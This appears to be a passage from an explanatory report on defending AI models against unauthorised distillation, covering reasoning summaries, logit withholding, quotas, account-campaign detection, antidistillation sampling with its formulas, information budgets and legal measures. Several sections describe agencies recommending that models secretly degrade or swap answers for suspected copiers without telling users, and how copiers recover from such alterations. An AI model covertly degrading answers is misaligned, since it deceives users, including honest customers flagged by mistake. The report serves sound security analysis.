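The first experiments compared the training methods on maths problems. Reinforcement learning beat distillation for almost every model, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. The proposed explanation uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Distillation raised pass@k for large k, so the student could sometimes solve problems it couldn't solve before. Reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably. A defence that only makes the student less reliable may therefore achieve little, because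 later training can make it reliable again.

Summaries turned out to have this weakness. The researchers trained a small Llama model on either a teacher's full traces or approximate traces rebuilt from summaries and answers. The rebuilt traces gave worse results at first, but reinforcement learning essentially closed the gap on the harder tests. The results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

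The student models had at most 3 billion parameters and trained only on maths, so summaries might protect more in other subjects. A developer could also return no summary, but it can't remove steps that belong in the answer. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and so does someone copying the model. Summaries can still keep passwords and access keys in the raw reasoning from reaching users.

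### Withholding logits

If a service returns only text, without probabilities, a copier has to train on the text. Most customers wouldn't miss the probabilities, though some developers use them to judge how confident a model is. Rinberg and colleagues recommend cutting short or randomising any probabilities a service does return, and limiting customers' control over temperature. These measures are easy to adopt and make it harder to calculate weights directly. They probably do little against distillation, since students trained on sampled answers did about as well as those trained on full probabilities in the comparison described earlier.

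A developer can also add controlled noise to the outputs, a method called differential privacy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists it among the options in the US government's September 2026 advisory. More noise makes copying harder but the answers less accurate.

### Identity checks and quotas

A quota limits how many answers each customer can collect. Suppose every account may receive 250,000 tokens a day, or 1 MB of text. One account would need 44 years to collect the 4 billion tokens in the post-training example. But one reseller of Claude ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and that many accounts could collect the same total within a day, at 200,000 tokens each.

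Quotas therefore depend on knowing which accounts belong to the same person or company. Identity checks can help, but they take honest customers' time, reduce their privacy, and have to detect false documents. The quota of 250,000 tokens, or about 190,000 words, wouldn't limit someone who reads every answer, but it would stop a programmer whose coding agents use several times as much.

### Detecting coordinated use

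A developer can also look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Help Net Security lists warning signs from the advisory, including use around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost immediately, and sudden changes in identifying data. The agencies also want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to share these signs, because a campaign spread over several services may look harmless to each of them.

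Javaheri and colleagues consider this more promising than altering single answers, because a set of related questions reveals more about its purpose than a single question. But they conclude from public reports that existing systems probably detect campaigns only in hindsight. Detection needs to be fast, because at its peak rate the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would have collected 4 billion tokens in about 16 hours, if each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens.

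Acting quickly means making more mistakes. Suppose a service has a million accounts and 3,500 of them belong to a campaign. A detector that finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 13,100 accounts, and three-quarters of them will be honest. A business whose software runs overnight could easily be among them. The developer would need to investigate before closing accounts, while the campaign continued.

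### Altering answers to suspected copiers

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American developers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the collected data less useful. When the evidence of malicious distillation is strong, the agencies want developers to do this without telling the user, according to *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers to suspected Chinese* (Hsiao, 2026).

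Help Net Security describes two levels of response. If a developer only suspects copying, it can vary its answers, limit the depth of reasoning, explain a correct answer in a different way, or switch the customer to a weaker model without notice. If it confirms the copying, it can secretly alter the answers themselves. The agencies also want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, since they could otherwise test the wrong model.

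The advantage of altering answers over closing accounts is that a copier may not notice the poor data until training has gone badly, whereas a blocked copier knows to open new accounts. But an honest customer flagged by mistake also gets worse answers and doesn't know to complain. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, those customers would get the altered answers too. Altering answers also wouldn't affect transcripts that a copier buys from users the developer has no reason to suspect.

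The NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect in order to detect such countermeasures. An alteration therefore has to be hard to notice and still harm the student model.

### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a systematic way to do this. The teacher favours tokens that would make a student trained on them worse. The developer doesn't know which student that will be, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in.

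1. The developer chooses a task to protect, such as maths, and measures the proxy's loss on it.
2. It calculates the gradient g, the direction in which a change to the proxy's weights θ_P raises that loss fastest.
3. It makes a slightly damaged copy of the proxy by moving the weights a small distance ε in that direction.
4. For every possible next token a, it compares the probabilities from the damaged and undamaged versions:

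Δ(a) = [ln p(a | θ_P + εg) − ln p(a | θ_P)] ÷ ε

5. The teacher, with weights θ_T, then draws its next token with a probability proportional to

exp(ln p(a | θ_T) ÷ T + λ × Δ(a))

Here T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the alteration. At λ = 0, this is ordinary sampling.

The developer really wants to know how much the proxy's loss would rise after a training step on token a. Such a step moves the weights by η∇ln p(a), where η is the step size, so for a small step the loss changes by about

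η × g · ∇ln p(a)

The dot product g · ∇ln p(a) is also the rate at which ln p(a) changes when the weights move in direction g, which step 4 measures. The developer therefore gets the result for every token in the vocabulary from two runs of the small proxy, without a separate training step and test for each one.

In the kettle example, the teacher gives "boiling" 67%, "hot" 24% and "empty" 9%. Suppose λ × Δ is 1 for "hot" and 0 for the other two. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities become 47%, 47% and 6%. The sentence still makes sense with either of the two likely words, but "hot" now appears about twice as often in the training data.

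Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student, so the method had to work on a different model family from the proxy's. They compared it with raising the temperature, which also makes the teacher's text worse. At the same teacher accuracy, antidistillation sampling harmed the student much more. It pushed the student below its pre-distillation score with the teacher still at 70% accuracy, while raising the temperature did so only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

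In a published example at a teacher accuracy of 82%, the reasoning for a simple savings problem is readable apart from a few slips. In another at 71%, the reasoning for a different problem is mostly unrelated words such as "fiber", although the solution after it is correct. Customers would notice this immediately if they could see the reasoning. If they couldn't, the developer would have to alter the answer instead.

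Later work supports the basic effect. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that the method lowers student accuracy by about 40% for a 20% drop in the teacher's on GSM8K. Others have tried to reduce the side effects:

- *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) finds that stronger protection usually costs accuracy and natural language. It proposes making the presentation of the reasoning more complex, to distract a student from the main steps.
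- *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) finds that earlier altered traces are easy to spot. It uses the sentences that most influence the rest of the reasoning, and its students still get worse.
- *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites traces to hinder training and can also add a watermark. A watermark may help identify a student afterwards but doesn't stop anyone from training it.

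The evidence against the method comes from Javaheri and colleagues, who applied it at three strengths, with a student of only 0.5 billion parameters. The alterations reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained at the two lower strengths did almost as well as one trained on unaltered text, and better than one that had skipped distillation. The strongest alteration had a lasting effect, but mainly because it had made the teacher so inaccurate. Alterations mild enough for customers to accept generally seem not to survive a copier's further training.

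The researchers think even a 10% loss of accuracy would be too much for a commercial service, since users would switch to a competitor. They know of no earlier study that tested a defence after reinforcement learning, so the results for newer methods may also be too optimistic.

### Budgets for information instead of bytes

A byte limit counts a routine answer the same as an answer of the same length that no other model could give. A developer could instead keep a running total of how much each customer may have learned about the model. The information limit derived earlier suggests adding, for each token, the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and those of a public reference model. The developer would stop answering when the total reached that customer's limit.

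An answer that a free open-weight model would also have given uses almost none of this budget. But customers pay for a leading model because it gives answers that free models can't, and those answers would use the most budget.

It is also hard to choose the size of the budget. At the kettle example's 0.21 bits per token, the 4.7 million tokens in s1 use about a million bits. A programmer whose agents receive 7 MB of text a day would use that many in less than three days. The 4 billion tokens in the post-training example use about 840 million bits, which would take the same programmer more than six years. A budget between these two amounts could stop one customer from collecting a large training set without disturbing most other customers, but it couldn't block the smallest sets. Customers could also pool their budgets, so the developer would still need identity checks.

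Nobody seems to have tried such a budget on ordinary text. In *Beyond Attestation*, Das (2026) proposes cumulative limits on information richer than ordinary text, such as logits, internal activations and any reasoning traces the service exposes. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no status as a standard.

In Das's design, the server may compute this information freely, but a gate controls its release. The gate checks who is asking, where the data would go and how much that party has already received. It also protects its records so an attacker can't reset the count by restoring an old copy of the system. The design could be useful against an employee or business partner who has permission to see some logits but not to collect millions of them. Das states that it doesn't restrict ordinary answers and that anyone allowed to collect those answers can still train on them.

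### Would very short answers starve a student?

If the service returns only yes or no, a student can't imitate the teacher's writing or reasoning, but it can still learn from grades. At one bit per attempt, grades for 16 attempts at each of the 50,000 problems in the earlier example total 100 KB, compared with 16 GB for the written examples, so even an extremely tight byte limit would let them through.

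A limit on the number of questions would work better. At 1,000 questions a day, one customer would need more than two years to get 800,000 grades, but 100 customers working together would need only eight days.

A student also learns less from grades than from written answers, because grades help only when some of its own attempts succeed. Extracting facts this way is slow too. Finding the right one among a million possibilities takes about 20 yes/no questions, so the copier could get a particular secret but not a large body of knowledge. Very short answers would keep a student from learning new methods and most facts, but would still help it improve at things it can sometimes do.

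The scheme in which a small model sends ten yes/no questions to a large one is a mixed case. The customer receives a full answer, but the small model generates it. When the ten bits turn a wrong solution into a correct one, the copier gets a useful training example that the small model couldn't have produced alone. How much a student model would improve by training on many such examples is unknown.

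### Three deployments

How much an output limit helps against distillation depends on how much the model has to send out. The table compares three ways of using the 1 TB model. The daily outputs are assumptions, and the times are for someone who controls the whole allowance and sends plain text.

| Deployment | Output limit per day | 1 TB of weights | 16 GB of post-training text | 19 MB of text, as in s1 |
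|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | 1 TB | 1 day | 23 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 100 vetted customers | 10 GB | 100 days | 1.6 days | 3 minutes |
| Internal use | 1 MB | 2,700 years | 44 years | 19 days |

The byte limit does nothing to stop distillation through the public service, so the developer has to rely on identity checks, quotas and detection, and can refuse questions on a few dangerous subjects. Javaheri and colleagues consider refusals sensible for a subject such as hacking, where Claude Fable 5's safeguards reportedly defeated one distillation attempt. These refusals also block honest questions from security specialists, but they don't affect most other customers.

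A developer that vets its customers knows who receives the answers and can enforce a contract. If each customer gets an equal share of 100 MB a day, one customer would need 160 days to collect the post-training text, which gives the developer time to notice. Collecting a dataset the size of s1's would still take less than five hours. Anthropic reported seeing no distillation attempts against its restricted Mythos models, which is weak evidence that vetting works. The drawback is that people who aren't given access can't use the model.

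A strict limit can hold back distillation when the model works inside the developer's own facilities and sends out almost nothing. To delay a training set of D tokens by t days, the limit has to satisfy

limit per day < D × b ÷ t

where b is the number of bytes per token after any compression. An intruder who compresses the post-training text to 0.09 of its size has about 1.4 GB to send. Delaying that by a year requires a limit below 4 MB a day. At 1 MB a day, it would take about four years.

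Even under this limit, the compressed s1 set would get out in less than two days, and 5 MB of training code and instructions would take five days. The developer also gives up the income from selling the model, and its employees can use long answers only inside the protected area.

Some systems need very little output. The verification server, for example, holds a copy of the model but only has to report which answers look suspicious, so Rinberg and colleagues consider output limits a more natural defence for it than for servers that answer customers.

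### Legal measures

According to ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems*, the Trump administration announced in an April 2026 White House memo that it intends to share information about foreign distillation attempts with American AI companies and help them coordinate. It was also exploring ways to hold the foreign organisations accountable. These are executive plans, not new laws, and the September advisory only makes recommendations.

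Diplomacy may affect what follows the memo. It appeared as President Trump was preparing to visit Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Sanctions would require convincing evidence about who ran a campaign, and most of the public evidence comes from the companies and government making the accusations. Sanctions might deter a large company that depends on foreign customers or suppliers, but they would have much less effect on an anonymous reseller. They also couldn't recover answers that a student model had already trained on.
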